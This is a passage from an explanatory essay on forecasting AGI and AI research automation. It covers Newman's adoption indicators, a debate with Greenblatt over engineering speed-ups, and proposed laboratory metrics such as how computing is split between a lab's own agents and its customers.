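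Several of Newman's signs of the fast path concern adoption. On that path, he expected agents to work for hours in open environments such as the internet, people to give AI longer tasks and find the results worth the wait, and use to spread beyond early adopters. He also listed better performance on problems without clear right answers, greater resistance to trickery, continued growth in spending on data centres, and roughly one major breakthrough a year, preferably including continual learning. He expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all in 2026.

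By late 2026, agents were working on long programming tasks and spending on data centres had soared, but agents had not spread evenly through ordinary work and continual learning remained unsolved. On Newman's own terms, these two shortfalls count against the fast path to AGI. They count much less against an automated coder, which needs to do only one of the many jobs in his 95%.

Newman thought regulation and entrenched interests could slow adoption without implying slow AI progress, provided they did not obstruct AI development itself. He treated inertia as a partial exception, because a sufficiently flexible AI system could adapt itself to a firm as a new employee does. If inertia kept a system out, the system might not be very flexible.

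Greenblatt asked whether these indicators would miss what mattered most. He gave about a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would be able to do most of a research engineer's job and would make OpenAI's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster, or 25% with some extra time for staff to adapt. He suspected that even this would not much change Newman's view of whether AGI could arrive by 2030, whereas he thought such a speed-up could quickly produce whatever else full automation required.

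Another participant doubted that it would, arguing that if ordinary engineering held research back, laboratories would already have hired enough engineers. He thought the scarce inputs were computing power and senior researchers' judgment about which large experiments to run. Greenblatt replied that laboratories would gladly hire good engineers who worked ten times as fast, around the clock and for almost nothing, and that engineering made up most of the labour in AI research.

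Their dispute shows that forecasters need a likelihood ratio for direct measurements too. A tenfold gain in engineering would move Greenblatt's forecast a lot and the sceptic's much less, because they disagree about what limits research. The gain seems to be coming later than expected. By August 2026 Greenblatt privately estimated the uplift to AI research labour at 1.7 times, according to the AI Futures Project. Yet he had raised his chance of full automation by the end of 2028, presumably because he gave more weight to the rate of improvement in programming than to the current gain.

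### Measuring research automation directly

Epoch AI complained in June 2026 that forecasters extrapolate trends that are easy to measure instead of tracking how close AI is to doing AI research. Chan and colleagues had proposed 14 metrics in March to fill this gap. The table lists the ten that bear on the extent of automation. The other four concern only the oversight of AI systems.

| Type | What laboratories would measure | Main difficulty |
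|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; results of people, agents and mixed teams on the same tasks; computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Tests are tidier than real research |
| Surveys | Staff's estimates of their productivity gains; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Answers are subjective |
| Operations | How researchers divide their time | Tracking raises privacy concerns |
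| Organisation | Number of researchers; division of computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions agents may take without approval | Other changes can produce the same pattern |

The split of computing power between a laboratory's own agents and its customers is especially useful for distinguishing research automation from commercial success. Company-wide growth should increase both uses, so if internal use grows much faster than customer use, the laboratory is probably handing more work to its own agents.

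Computing's share of research spending is simpler to calculate. A laboratory that spends $6 billion of a $9 billion research budget on computing has a share of 67%. The share should rise as agents replace paid labour, but a larger training run or a rise in chip prices would also raise it.

The number of researchers can mislead in the opposite way. Until automation is complete, agents may make each researcher more valuable, because people still do the work that limits the pace of research. A laboratory could therefore hire more researchers while automating most of their old tasks, and a forecaster watching for layoffs would miss the change.

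Chan and colleagues consider several of these figures fairly easy to collect. Companies already record their payrolls and plan their computing use carefully. Publishing the figures is harder because how a company divides its computing power could reveal its strategy to competitors. The paper suggests that companies report some metrics confidentially to governments, perhaps for release as industry-wide totals. Independent organisations could check companies' results and run surveys with standard questions, which would make laboratories easier to compare.

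Better metrics would still give limited warning. Most of them, like adoption figures, record automation only after it has happened, though they avoid the extra delay while outside firms learn to use the technology. They could also show near-complete automation while one remaining human task still held research back. If AI then took over that task, progress might accelerate sharply with little change in the metrics.
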